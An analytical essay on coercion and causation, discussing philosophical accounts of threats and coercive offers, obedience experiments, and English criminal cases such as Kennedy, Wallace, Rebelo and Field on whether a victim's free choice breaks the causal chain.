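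The two definitions of influence that we applied to Curley, the bribed mayor, lacked a baseline. The bribe and the threat to publish his letters gave him equally strong incentives, but refusing the bribe would have left him where he was before, while defying the threat would have left him worse off.

Nozick describes the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", then gives a case in which these words are ambiguous. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he says that he will not beat the slave the next morning if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave can expect from experience, since refusing would only bring the usual beating, but it is a threat if the baseline is what the owner is morally required to do, since he should not beat the slave at all. Most people would say that a slave who does A to escape the beating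 is acting under coercion.

Nozick's solution is to use whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. This gives the right answer, but it is not clear why preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge. Michael Gorr therefore argues that they should matter in every case. But people would also prefer to have electricity without paying for it, so on his view an electricity company that cuts off customers for not paying would seem to be coercing them.

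Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) mostly uses the moral baseline. His test for coercion has two parts. First, the proposer must indicate that if the recipient refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second part depends on what the proposer demands. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but not to commit a murder.

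The moral baseline handles the slave easily, but other cases are more difficult:

- **The swimmer.** A man in a boat will rescue a drowning swimmer only if she promises him $10,000. He is threatening her if he has a duty to rescue her, and otherwise he is making an offer. Wertheimer's test therefore can't tell us whether he coerces her until we know what strangers owe one another.
- **The blackmailer.** Someone threatens to report a criminal to the police unless he joins a clinical trial. Reporting him would not make him worse off than he ought to be, so by the first part of the test this is not a threat. According to Kiener, some philosophers add that a proposal is also illegitimate if it ties a permissible act to an unrelated demand.
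- **The police officer.** "Drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the suspect even if the officer has every right to say it. Those who define coercion by its wrongness have to deny this.

David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) presents a more general objection. Intuitively, coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. But if we have to know that a proposal is wrong before we can call it coercive, we can't explain why it is wrong by saying that it coerces.

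This objection is convincing about whether the person acts freely. The suspect and the gunman's victim face much the same choice, and the suspect's deliberation would have been no less free if the officer had turned out to be an impostor. But when we ask whether someone is bound by a promise or deserves blame, whether the other person had a right to pressure her does seem to matter. Wertheimer himself allows different baselines for different purposes.

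### Threats that overpower the will

In a 1973 essay, Harry Frankfurt analyses coercion by asking what the threat does to the victim's will. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout on the essay, describes his example of a person with a pathological terror of bees, who will be stung unless she performs some act. She may recognise that the sting would be the lesser evil and still be unable to stop her fear from determining what she does. Frankfurt thinks this is true coercion, because the threat arouses an irresistible desire that she would prefer not to be moved by. By contrast, someone who gives up her purse because she judges it the most reasonable thing to do is making a choice and is morally responsible for it.

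On this view, a gunman does not coerce a victim who coolly decides that her purse is not worth dying for, and few other philosophers have accepted this. But the bee example does reveal a problem with Dretske's remark. The terrified person acts intentionally, to avoid the sting, but no reason for standing firm would have changed what she did. Her act is therefore less free than ordinary rational action, and not only in a moral sense. Dretske's remark seems to hold only for victims who stay calm.

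Frankfurt also holds that it makes no difference to freedom whether the pressure comes from a person. At a fork in the road, one man goes right because someone on the hillside will start an avalanche if he goes left. Another man goes right because he can see that natural conditions will cause an avalanche on the left. If the desire to live moves both irresistibly, Frankfurt sees no reason to call one freer than the other. This seems correct, but most philosophers would say that only the first man is coerced, since they assume that only a person can coerce someone. If they are right, whether someone was coerced depends partly on the coercer, and we cannot determine it from the state of the victim's will alone.

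If coercion depends on an irresistible desire, offers can coerce too. Frankfurt imagines a man who prefers fame to obscurity but does not want to be moved by this preference. When someone offers to make him famous, he tries to refuse and cannot. Many philosophers would reply that he is tempted, not coerced. It is harder to say this about someone who accepts an offer out of desperate need.

### Can an offer coerce?

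In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg discusses a poor woman whose child will die without expensive treatment. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she will have sex with him. Feinberg holds that the millionaire coerces her, because he arranges her options so that she must either comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence.

Feinberg measures the pressure on a person by how much worse the alternative is for her than doing what the other person demands. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), another lecture handout, gives his formula:

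differential pressure = cost of threat − cost of demand

How bad each outcome is depends on the person's own values. If the woman rates her child's death as 100 on some scale of badness and sex with the millionaire as 40, the pressure on her is the difference, 60. A gunman could put her under the same pressure by threatening to kill the child. Feinberg concludes that if the gunman leaves her no real choice, neither does the millionaire.

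Feinberg accepts that the millionaire also makes the mother freer. Before the offer, the only course open to her led to her child's death. The offer gives her a second option, which is the only one she can bear to take. He therefore calls the proposal a coercive offer that enhances freedom, and sees no contradiction in this.

Joan McGregor reaches a similar conclusion about unequal bargains by looking at power. On her account, when a weaker party depends on a stronger one and has no alternative, the stronger party can coerce her by taking advantage of its influence over whether some great evil befalls her. The millionaire seems to meet these conditions whether or not he had anything to do with the child's illness.

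One argument on the other side is that the millionaire takes nothing away from the mother. If she refuses, she is where she would have been if they had never met, whereas the gunman's victim would have been better off never meeting him. Another is that Feinberg's own definition of coercion requires the coercer to have intervened actively, so that the victim can't both refuse and escape the consequence. The child's illness and the mother's poverty, not the millionaire, prevent her from both refusing and saving the child. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* points out, Feinberg seems to weaken or even abandon the requirement of active intervention to include the millionaire.

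The third argument is that Feinberg's measure of pressure gives strange results when we apply it to offers. Suppose a surgeon will perform the same operation for ten dollars. The woman loses almost nothing by paying, so the differential pressure is nearly 100, much more than the millionaire exerts. If pressure alone made an offer coercive, the surgeon's offer would be more coercive than the millionaire's. The millionaire's offer is objectionable because of what he asks in return, yet asking for more would reduce the pressure.

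These arguments suggest that the millionaire exploits her desperation but does not coerce her. Changing the story can change this verdict. If a hospital doctor who already has a duty to treat the child demands sex first, he is threatening to withhold something he owes her. Or suppose the millionaire has secretly stopped a charity from paying for the treatment. This would resemble Zimmerman's example of an employer who prevents anyone from building boats to leave an island, then offers the people there starvation wages. Zimmerman calls this offer coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the dispute may be largely verbal, since the coercion seems to lie in keeping people on the island, not in offering them work.

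Even if the millionaire does not coerce her, she may still be choosing in bad conditions. Kiener reports Michael Garnett's distinction between two reasons for calling a person coerced, which may explain why people disagree about her. Sometimes we mean that someone wrongs her, as the gunman does, and sometimes that it is bad for her to be so constrained that she has to accept another person's dire offer. Feinberg similarly thinks that her agreement may be valid for one legal purpose but not for another.

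### Orders to give an electric shock

People who have harmed others under pressure often say they did not feel responsible. Stanley Milgram heard this from participants in his obedience experiments, many of whom followed orders to give what they believed were severe electric shocks. But *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* notes that people may also say this to avoid blame. Emilie Caspar and her colleagues therefore looked for a measure that does not depend on what people say about their responsibility. They published their first results in *Current Biology* in 2016.

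Their measure relies on *temporal binding*. If someone presses a key and hears a tone a moment later, she tends to judge the delay to be shorter than if her finger had moved involuntarily. Psychologists use this as an indirect sign of her *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an action and its consequences. In the 2016 experiment, pairs of participants could give each other mildly painful shocks in return for small sums of money. Sometimes they chose freely and sometimes the experimenter told them what to do. The binding effect was weaker when they followed orders, although they pressed the key themselves in both conditions. Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, give an effect size of 0.63 for the second of the 2016 experiments, which is medium-sized by the usual conventions. It means that the average difference between the two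 conditions was 0.63 times the standard deviation of that difference across participants.

The same laboratory has repeated the experiment in different forms. In *Only giving orders*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. Agents again showed a reduced sense of agency when they followed orders. Commanders also showed a reduced sense of agency when they used an agent to deliver the shocks, so the sense of agency that agents lost did not pass to the commanders.

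The 2021 study had more mixed results. Thirty pairs took part, and the analysis included 25 people who performed the task in a brain scanner and 25 who performed it outside. On each trial, the agent heard "Give a shock", "Don't give a shock" or "You can decide". She then pressed one of two keys, and a tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds. Each shock earned her five pence, whether or not she had been told to give it. The average delay was 500 milliseconds, so we can work out the average estimates from the published binding scores:

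| Group | Free choice | Following orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the scanner | 427 ms | 426 ms | −1 ms |
| Outside the scanner | 308 ms | 324 ms | 16 ms |

People in the scanner estimated practically the same delay in both conditions. Those outside the scanner judged the delay to be slightly longer when they followed orders, as in the earlier studies. But their average difference was 16 milliseconds with a standard deviation of about 42, which gives an effect size a little under 0.4 and is not very secure in a group of 25. They had also all just been the victim, which may have affected how they behaved as agents. The participants in the scanner did, however, feel much less responsible when they followed orders, and their average rating of responsibility fell by more than 60 per cent.

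Caspar and her colleagues call the condition with orders "coercion", but nobody threatened the participants. Both keys worked on every trial, and the experimenter announced no penalty for pressing the wrong one. Participants in the scanner disobeyed an average of 1.4 of their 48 orders. The experiments therefore meet neither Nozick's first condition nor Wertheimer's requirement that the person has no reasonable choice but to give in. They study obedience, and people may obey because they trust the experimenter or feel that they have agreed to take part.

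The meaning of the change in binding is also uncertain. Binding can occur when people merely watch actions in a virtual environment, so weaker binding does not show that someone acted less freely. The lower ratings of responsibility may be accurate, since the experimenter who gave the orders shared the responsibility. To find out how the gunman's victim experiences her act, researchers would have to penalize disobedience and compare people who obey to avoid the penalty with people who obey a mere request. Even then, a victim could feel that handing over her purse was entirely her own decision and still have been coerced.

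## The prepared syringe: when a free act breaks the causal chain in law

When a gunman makes a cashier open the safe, a court can find that he caused the loss, because he left her no acceptable alternative. Causation is harder to decide when the last person to act did have an acceptable alternative. On 10 September 1996, Simon Kennedy visited Marco Bosque's room in the hostel where both men lived. Bosque said he wanted something to make him sleep, so Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself, gave back the empty syringe and soon stopped breathing. He died in hospital.

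A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. The House of Lords, then England's highest criminal court, quashed the conviction ten years later in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* because Kennedy had not caused Bosque to take the drug.

### Three appeals

In English law, a person can commit manslaughter by causing a death through an unlawful and dangerous act. Kennedy had broken the law by supplying heroin, but this alone was not enough for manslaughter. Waller (1998) explains in *Kennedy, R. v* that the Court of Appeal had already considered the case of a man named Dalby, who gave tablets to a friend who injected himself and died. The court held that supplying the tablets was not the kind of act required for manslaughter, because it would have harmed nobody if the friend had not then used them dangerously.

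Kennedy had done more than Dalby, because he had handed over a ready-to-use syringe. At his trial in 1997, the judge asked the jury whether Kennedy had given Bosque the heroin "for immediate injection" and whether this was a significant cause of the death. The jury answered yes to both, and the judge sentenced Kennedy to five years in prison. Lord Justice Waller and his colleagues dismissed his first appeal. They thought Bosque had acted unlawfully by injecting himself, and Kennedy by encouraging him.

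But injecting oneself with heroin is not a crime in England. The Court of Appeal recognised this in another case in 2001. CCRC's *Kennedy, Simon* describes how the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, then sent Kennedy's case back to the court. In 2005 the judges upheld the conviction again, but on a different ground. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, a digest of cases for criminal lawyers, they held that a jury could convict Kennedy if he and Bosque were both engaged in the single activity of administering the drug.

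The Lords rejected this too. The 1861 statute applies to anyone who administers a noxious substance to another person, causes someone else to administer it to that person, or causes that person to take it. nzcriminallaw's *Causing trouble* (2007) quotes the Lords' answer to the claim that Kennedy had administered the heroin. Kennedy had supplied it and prepared the syringe, but Bosque "had a choice whether to inject himself or not", and he injected himself knowing what he was doing.

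That left the possibility that Kennedy had caused Bosque to take it. The prosecution had conceded that he had not, but the Lords wanted to explain why, since earlier courts had misapplied causation. Their opinion, reprinted in Middle Temple's *Respondent's Bundle*, gives the example of someone who puts a noxious substance in food that another person then eats unknowingly. The first person has caused the second to take the substance. But if a person makes a voluntary and informed decision to take something, nobody has caused him to take it.

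The Court of Appeal had asked the Lords when someone who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes it and dies. A later judgment published by The National Archives quotes the Lords' reply: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." They also overruled a decision against Rogers, who had held a belt around his friend's arm to raise a vein while the friend injected himself. LCCSA reports that the Court of Appeal had treated Rogers's part in the mechanics of the injection as decisive, but the Lords gave that weight to the friend's choice to inject himself.

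The Lords start from the premise that the criminal law "generally assumes the existence of free will." They list exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Otherwise, courts treat informed adults of sound mind as able to make their own decisions. The Lords quote the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that urging you to do something, or telling you that it will pay or that it is your duty, may make you much more likely to do it. But it does not cause you to do it in the sense in which putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil.

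This is close to our narrow sense of "cause". In the broad sense, Kennedy did help cause the injection, since Bosque could not have injected that heroin if Kennedy had not brought it. The Lords did not claim to have shown that people have free will. A determinist could accept their ruling as a decision about which acts to attribute to whom.

They did not investigate whether Bosque himself chose freely, either. By Waller's account, he had spent the afternoon drinking and had more vodka that evening. This may have made him less able to weigh the risk of adding heroin, even though Kennedy had warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. But the question put to the Lords described him as taking the drug freely and voluntarily, and the prosecution did not rely on any of the exceptions. *Kennedy* therefore establishes what follows if the user's act is free, but gives very little guidance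 on how to determine whether it is.

### Tracing a forest fire

The rule comes from Hart and Honoré's *Causation in the Law*. In their example, someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If a light breeze then spreads the flames and the forest burns down, the smoker caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, we say that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not.

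The breeze and the stranger play the same part in the sequence, since each keeps alive a fire that would otherwise have gone out. Hart and Honoré conclude that in ordinary life, as well as in law, a free, deliberate and informed act usually limits how far back we trace a cause. When we look for the cause of the forest fire, we trace it back through the breeze but stop at the stranger. On their view, he may still have been influenced, perhaps by a grudge against the landowner. We could ask how he came by the grudge, but we would then be explaining his act, not looking for whoever burned down the forest.

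An act is not free in their sense if the agent does it to save himself from danger or to perform a legal duty. Waller discusses Pagett, who fired at police officers while using a girl as a shield. The officers fired back and killed her. Pagett was guilty of her manslaughter, although he did not fire the fatal shot, because returning fire in self-defence was not voluntary in the required sense. An act that someone performs in a panic may not be deliberate. An act is not informed if the agent is seriously mistaken about what he is doing, so someone who deceives him may remain the cause of the result. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Field 2026 EWCA Crim 413 press summary* (2026) shows that judges still test whether an act was free, deliberate and informed.

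Hart and Honoré do not think that people can influence one another only by depriving them of a free choice. They describe a separate relation, in which one person provides another with a reason for acting. It ranges from advising someone to inducing him with a reward, and it typically has four features:

1. The second person understands what the first has said or done.
2. This is at least part of his reason for acting.
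3. He forms the intention to act only afterwards.
4. The first person intends him to act in this way, unless she is merely giving advice.

They thought this relation differs from ordinary causation because it doesn't depend on a generalisation. Ben can say that he took the bus because of what Anna told him without implying that he always acts on news of this kind. Davidson's reply about the stone and the window applies here too, so this may not be a good argument that providing reasons is not causation at all. The four features still usefully describe how one person gets another to act without taking away his choice.

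Kennedy's case does not fit that description very well. Bosque asked for heroin before Kennedy prepared it, so he already had a reason to inject himself, and Kennedy gave him the means. Hart and Honoré treat providing someone with an opportunity as a separate relation, and it is usually a weaker connection than persuading them.

### Why there have to be accomplices

If we trace the cause of a death back only to the last free act, someone who hires a killer has not caused the victim's death. To avoid letting her go free, the law treats her as an accomplice. Her guilt derives from the killer's, because he committed a crime and she intentionally helped or encouraged him to do it. Williams, whom nzcriminallaw quotes, thought the category of accomplice was invented to cover such cases: "Principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help." If persuading someone to commit a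 crime counted as causing its result, there would be no need to distinguish persuaders from perpetrators.

This distinction separates Lewis's two hosts. The host who does not know about the poison makes no informed choice, so you are the murderer and he is your instrument. The host who knowingly serves the poison for your money is the murderer, and you are his accomplice. You may receive the same sentence in either case, but the prosecution has to prove different things.

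This solution leaves a gap when the person who acts commits no crime. Bosque did nothing illegal by injecting himself, so Kennedy could not be his accomplice. Kennedy was still guilty of supplying heroin, for which he had received a separate three-year sentence. nzcriminallaw points out that in countries where using heroin is a crime, he would have been guilty of assisting that crime, and that this could be the unlawful act manslaughter requires. The prosecution would presumably still have to explain how he caused the death. A legislature can also fill the gap by making the influence itself a crime, as many have done with encouraging suicide.

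### A victim who asked to die

Mark van Dongen's choice to die was free by one legal standard and arguably not by another. In September 2015 his former partner, Berlinah Wallace, threw sulphuric acid over him in Bristol. He lost a leg and most of his sight, and was left paralysed from the neck down and in pain that his doctors could not relieve. In November 2016 his father took him to a hospital in Belgium, where he learned that the paralysis was permanent. He asked for euthanasia, which Belgian law allows under strict conditions, and doctors ended his life on 2 January 2017.

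The prosecution charged Wallace with murder. Sharp (2018), in *Wallace, R v*, reports that two judges disagreed about the charge. Sir John Royce, who allowed it to go to trial, compared van Dongen to a man on a clifftop whose attacker has handcuffed him and set him on fire, and who jumps off to escape the pain. Royce thought a jury could surely find that the attacker caused the man's death. But the trial judge, Mrs Justice May, withdrew the charge from the jury. She said the man on the cliff was about to die anyway, whereas van Dongen could have survived. She thought that respect for his decision, and for that of his doctors, required her to treat the decision as disconnecting his death from the attack.

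The Court of Appeal reversed her ruling in March 2018. Lady Justice Sharp accepted that informed adults make their own decisions, as the Lords had held in *Kennedy*, but thought a jury could find that van Dongen's decision was not free in the sense they meant. He was responding to terrible circumstances that Wallace had created and that continued until he died. He had to make a choice he would never otherwise have faced. His Belgian doctors had confirmed that his request was voluntary and not the result of external pressure, but Sharp held that this did not settle whether it was voluntary under the English law of causation.

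Kennedy gave Bosque an additional option, and Bosque could have gone to bed without taking it, whereas Wallace took away every option that van Dongen would have wanted. Van Dongen deliberated clearly, and he would presumably have withdrawn his request for euthanasia if the doctors had found a cure, so his choice was responsive to reasons. But he had no acceptable alternative, because Wallace had deliberately deprived him of one. She did not coerce him into asking for euthanasia, however, since she did not threaten him to make him ask. A court can therefore find that someone did not act freely, and attribute the result to another person, even without coercion.

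The doctors' act is harder to explain in this way. They were not in pain, they knew exactly what they were doing, and Belgian law allowed them to refuse, so their act seems to be a perfect example of a free, deliberate and informed intervention. Sharp replied that a jury could regard their act and van Dongen's request as a single response to the injuries, because the doctors merely did for him what he could not do with his own hands. She also compared two victims of the same attack, one who can still take his own life and one who needs help to do so. It would be odd if the attacker were responsible only for the first victim's death. This does seem odd, but the argument concerns what the law ought to say about the attacker and gives no reason to think that the doctors' act was unfree.

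Sharp ordered a new trial and suggested that the jury be asked whether the acid attack was a significant and operating cause of van Dongen's death, and whether it was reasonably foreseeable, when Wallace threw the acid, that van Dongen would take his own life because of his injuries. For the second question, she told jurors to consider whether his decision was within the range of responses to be expected from a victim in his situation. Courts had used a similar test in a case where a woman jumped from a moving car to escape a man's advances. The judges there said that if a victim does something so "daft" that no reasonable person could foresee it, her voluntary act breaks the causal chain.

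This is a strange use of "voluntary", because someone who panics and does something absurd is not acting more freely than someone who panics and does something sensible. The test seems to identify reactions for which it would be unfair to blame the attacker, whether or not the victim chose them freely.

In May 2018 the new jury found Wallace guilty of throwing a corrosive substance with intent but, as BBC's *Acid attack* reports, cleared her of murder and manslaughter. Guildhall Chambers' *Richard Smith QC secures the acquittal of Berlinah Wallace* (2018), from her barrister's chambers, presents this as agreement with his argument that she did not legally cause the death. English juries give no reasons, but this is probably right. The conviction shows that the jurors were sure she threw the acid intending serious injury. Throwing it was an unlawful and dangerous act, so if they had also been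 sure that it caused van Dongen's death, they should have convicted her of at least manslaughter. We cannot tell whether they thought that van Dongen's choice was free, that the doctors' choice was, or that nobody could have foreseen what happened.

The judge gave Wallace a life sentence, with a minimum of 12 years before she could apply for release. In *R v Berlinah Wallace Sentencing Remarks*, Davies (2018) said that van Dongen chose to end his life as a result of the injuries Wallace had inflicted, but that, because of the acquittal, she was not sentencing Wallace for his death. Her remarks are consistent with the acquittal because the attack was a cause of his death in the broad sense, as even the defence had accepted. The jury had decided only that it was not proved to be a cause in the sense that murder or manslaughter requires.

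### A buyer who knew the danger

Bernard Rebelo sold DNP, a toxic industrial chemical, over the internet as a slimming aid. Eloise Parry, a 21-year-old student with an eating disorder, bought some in 2015 and died after taking it. Her doctor, her social worker and her friends had warned her that it could kill her. The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Rebelo* (2021) quotes a message she sent to a friend two days before she died, saying that "the psychological desperation to take the pills is so hard to fight". She also wrote that the pills gave her a feeling of control that she knew was delusional.

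Rebelo's lawyers argued that Parry was an autonomous adult who had made a foolish decision. The prosecution replied that her illness and the drug itself had weakened her free will. A jury convicted Rebelo of two forms of manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in 2019. It held, by analogy with *Kennedy*, that merely putting the chemical on the market was not the kind of dangerous act that unlawful act manslaughter requires. But he could still be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter, which means causing a death by an extremely serious breach of a duty of care. The court ordered a new trial on that charge because the trial judge had confused autonomy with mental capacity.

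Under English statute, capacity is a person's ability to make a particular decision. The trial judge had told jurors, in effect, that a lack of capacity was enough to show that Parry lacked autonomy. The Court of Appeal thought that her capacity was relevant, but that the jury also had to determine whether her decision to take the drug might have been free, deliberate and informed.

The second jury also convicted Rebelo, and he received seven years in prison. He appealed again, arguing that even if Parry's decision was not fully free, the jury should have considered whether it was so unreasonable that it "eclipsed" his negligence. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2021. The prosecution had to prove that Parry's decision was not fully free, voluntary and informed. If there was reasonable doubt about this, Rebelo had only set the scene for her decision and had not caused her death.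 If the jury was sure, they could find that his negligence was a substantial cause without also considering whether her decision had eclipsed it.

The verdict seems reasonable, but the court's explanation of the test is incomplete. It said that "fully free, voluntary and informed" referred to Parry's ability to assess the risk and understand the consequences, and to her appreciation of the danger to her health. This mostly explains "informed". Parry's messages suggest that she understood the danger quite well but could not make herself act on it, like the person with a phobia who knows that the lift is safe and still takes the stairs. If that is what made her decision less than free, the important question was how far she could control what she did, rather than how much she knew, and nobody asked that question about Bosque.

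### Can a free act have a cause?

Joel Feinberg criticises Hart and Honoré in his essay "Causing Voluntary Actions". He argues that people can and do cause one another to act voluntarily, and that the more predictable someone's response is, the less inclined we are to say that it breaks the causal chain, even if it is fully voluntary. Suppose a man knows that his neighbour always answers a certain insult with a punch. If he uses the insult and the neighbour hits him, it is natural to say that the man caused the fight, although the neighbour was calm enough to have walked away.

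This is a good description of how people talk about quarrels. It also makes *Kennedy* look doubtful, because a man who has asked for heroin and is holding a full syringe will very predictably use it. But predictability alone can't make one person the cause of another's act. A newsagent who sells a regular customer his daily cigarettes knows that he will smoke them, yet it would be odd to say that she causes him to smoke. Hart and Honoré can also say that their account already covers the man with the insult, who provoked his neighbour and so gave him a reason to hit. They can blame the man for this without saying that he caused the punch in the way that he might cause a glass to fall.

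Michael Moore's *Causation and Responsibility* (2009) raises a more fundamental objection. Moore thinks that causation is a natural relation and that a free choice does not interrupt it. A contribution can weaken as a causal chain grows longer, until it is too small to matter. But a free choice could cut it off only if free choices had no causes, and Moore, as a compatibilist, sees no reason to believe this. He has also argued that a separate law of accomplices is largely superfluous, because most people who help or persuade someone to commit a crime contribute causally to the result, and courts could hold them responsible for that contribution directly.

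This objection would be decisive if Hart and Honoré meant that nothing causes a free act, but their forest fire example does not require that claim. They can agree that the smoker's cigarette was among the conditions that led to the destruction of the forest, and say that we trace the destruction back no further than the stranger because we want to know whose doing it was. Williams makes a similar qualification in the passage the Lords quote, where he says that a voluntary act starts a new chain of causation "within the doctrine of responsibility". This reply saves the rule but concedes something to Moore, because it makes the rule a principle for attributing results to people rather than a discovery about where causal influence ends. Moore's view, in turn, creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks Kennedy should not be guilty of killing Bosque. Kennedy handed over the syringe seconds before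 the injection, so his contribution was neither small nor remote, and the reason for not holding him guilty would have to be one that has nothing to do with causation.

A third group of critics think that judges decide whom they want to hold liable and then say that this person caused the harm. The judgments themselves give this view some support. Sharp says that considerations of policy and value judgments necessarily enter into causation. In an earlier case, *Empress Car*, the Lords had held a company liable for polluting a river although an unknown person had opened the tap on its diesel tank. A summary of *Regina v Finlay* shows that the Court of Appeal relied on that decision in 2003 when it told judges to treat a drug user's free act as only one factor for the jury. The Lords ended this approach in *Kennedy*. They explained that the law against pollution imposes strict liability to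 protect rivers, and that the question in *Empress Car* was what caused the pollution, not what caused the stranger to open the tap.

Hart and Honoré would accept that policy decides which question a court must answer, but not that it also dictates the answer. The purpose of a statute may be a good reason to ask only whether a firm's diesel got into the river. *Kennedy* supports them, since a court that cared only about deterring people from supplying dangerous drugs would have upheld the conviction, as Rebelo's was. The two outcomes differ largely because the judges took Bosque's choice to be free and a jury was sure that Parry's was not. The critics have a stronger case with the Belgian doctors. Their choice was as free as any in these cases, yet according to Sharp it still need not have broken the chain.

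## The man deceived into drinking: choices made on false beliefs

The House of Lords accepted in *Kennedy* that deception can stop a decision from being free and informed. Nobody had deceived Bosque, so the Lords did not have to decide which deceptions do so. The question came up in the case of Benjamin Field, whom a jury convicted in 2019 of murdering Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher. On the prosecution's account, Field gave Farquhar strong whisky, intending it to kill him. Farquhar knew it was whisky and drank it willingly, but he did not know that Field wanted him dead.

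An annex to the Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) sets out the facts. Farquhar was 69, a novelist who still lectured at the University of Buckingham. He had never reconciled his homosexuality with his Christian beliefs and had stayed celibate, and although he had many friends, he was lonely. Field, a student there in his early twenties, pretended to love him. Field moved into Farquhar's house in November 2013, went through a "betrothal ceremony" with him the next year, and persuaded him to change his will in Field's favour. During 2015 Field secretly drugged him with sedatives and hallucinogens, often in his food or drink. He also moved and hid things to make Farquhar doubt himself, and suggested to others that Farquhar was drinking too much.

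On 26 October 2015, Farquhar's cleaner found him dead on the sofa. He seemed to have drunk himself to death, and Field inherited. The police re-examined the death only after Field had deceived a neighbour, Anne Moore-Martin, in much the same way and her niece had become suspicious. A second post-mortem found that Farquhar had died from alcohol combined with Dalmane, a sedative prescribed for insomnia. The amount of Dalmane was consistent with an ordinary dose. No direct evidence showed whether Farquhar took it himself or Field slipped it to him, and the pathologist could neither confirm nor rule out smothering.

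Field admitted the false relationships, the drugging and several frauds, but denied murder. He said he had left the whisky out to tempt and test Farquhar, who was trying not to drink on his doctor's advice, and had gone home before Farquhar touched it. The prosecution relied heavily on Field's notebooks. In one note, he recorded that Farquhar "suicides not". In another, which he claimed to have written after the death, he mentioned strong malt whisky, feeding Dalmane and "less air". The jury must have rejected his claim that he left early. It cleared him of conspiring to murder Moore-Martin and of attempted murder.

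### The judge's direction

The trial judge told the jury that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of his death even if he agreed to drink it, unless Farquhar knew that Field was offering it in order to kill him. In that case, Farquhar's decision to drink it would be the only cause in law. When the jurors asked what followed if the two men had been drinking together, the judge repeated the distinction and told them they could convict if Farquhar did not know of the plan.

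Murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure, so the jury had to consider what Field intended in any case. Under this direction, his concealment of that intention also determined whether Farquhar's decision to drink broke the causal chain. Applied elsewhere, this reasoning would have surprising results. If a dealer in Kennedy's position had secretly hoped that his customer would die, that hope would make him the cause of the death, even though he supplied the same drug in the same way to someone who knew just as much about its dangers.

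### The weak swimmer

Field's barrister, David Jeremy, argued on appeal that Farquhar's voluntary drinking had displaced Field's responsibility. But he conceded that a person's hidden intention can sometimes matter. In his example, someone encourages a weak swimmer to go into the water and promises to help if he gets into difficulty, but does not intend to. If the swimmer drowns, the person who made the promise may be guilty of killing him.

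In March 2021 the judges used this example to uphold the conviction. They reasoned that Farquhar would have believed he was drinking with someone who loved him and would look after him. Whisky and Dalmane would gradually impair his judgment, and once he was in trouble Field would be "a mere bystander, or worse". Field's secret purpose had therefore "changed the nature of the act", and Farquhar's decision to drink was not free, voluntary and informed.

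The example shows that another person's intentions can affect how dangerous an act is, since swimming beside a rescuer is safer than swimming alone. But the swimmer goes into the water *because* of the promise. The 2021 judges assumed that Farquhar had relied on Field in a similar way, but they cited no evidence that he drank because he expected Field to look after him.

Field asked the court to reopen the appeal, but in March 2022 a different panel refused to give him what it called a "second go". It did not consider whether the first panel had been right about causation. The judges said that if the first decision was badly wrong, Field could apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which could send the case back even without new evidence.

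### Deception about sex

The Commission referred the case in August 2025. It normally needs evidence or an argument that the courts have not heard, but Parliament allows it to refer a case without either in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Gap's *Ben Field granted retrial for Maids Moreton murder conviction* reports that the Commission had never used this power before. The Commission thought the argument the first panel had rejected deserved another hearing. It also put forward what it regarded as a new argument, comparing Farquhar's decision to drink with consent to sex obtained by deception.

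Courts have long had to decide which lies make such consent invalid. The 2026 judgment lists several of the cases:

- In *Papadimitropoulos* (1957), a woman had sex with a man because she wrongly believed that they were married. The High Court of Australia held that this was not rape.
- In *Linekar* (1995), a man had sex with a prostitute and had never intended to pay her. The English Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for rape.
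- In *Assange* (2011), an extradition case, the court held that a woman who agrees to sex only if the man uses a condom does not consent to sex without one.
- In *Monica* (2019), an environmental activist had a relationship with a man without knowing that he was an undercover police officer. The court upheld a decision not to prosecute him for rape.
- In *Lawrance* (2020), a man falsely told a woman that he had had a vasectomy. The Court of Appeal held that this did not invalidate her consent.

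Roughly, these decisions distinguish lies about the sexual act itself from lies about its background or consequences. If the same distinction applies to drinking, it helps Field. Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky, and Field's murderous purpose resembles Linekar's intention not to pay. But the Sexual Offences Act 2003 also treats a person as not consenting if the defendant intentionally deceived her about the "nature or purpose" of the act. A prosecutor could answer that Field concealed his purpose from Farquhar.

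The Court of Appeal did not try to resolve this. It observed that the argument was not really new, because all these cases were older than the 2021 judgment. It also doubted that the decisions on sexual offences were entirely coherent, and saw little to gain from applying them to a more straightforward area of law. This seems wise, because a court in a rape case has to determine whether someone agreed to a particular sexual act, while the court in Field's case had to determine whether to attribute a death to the man who drank the whisky or to the man who gave it to him.

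### The conviction falls

The court normally has to follow its own earlier decisions. But because Parliament had allowed the Commission to refer a case in exceptional circumstances, the judges held that they could consider for themselves whether the 2021 panel had been right. In April 2026 they quashed the murder conviction.

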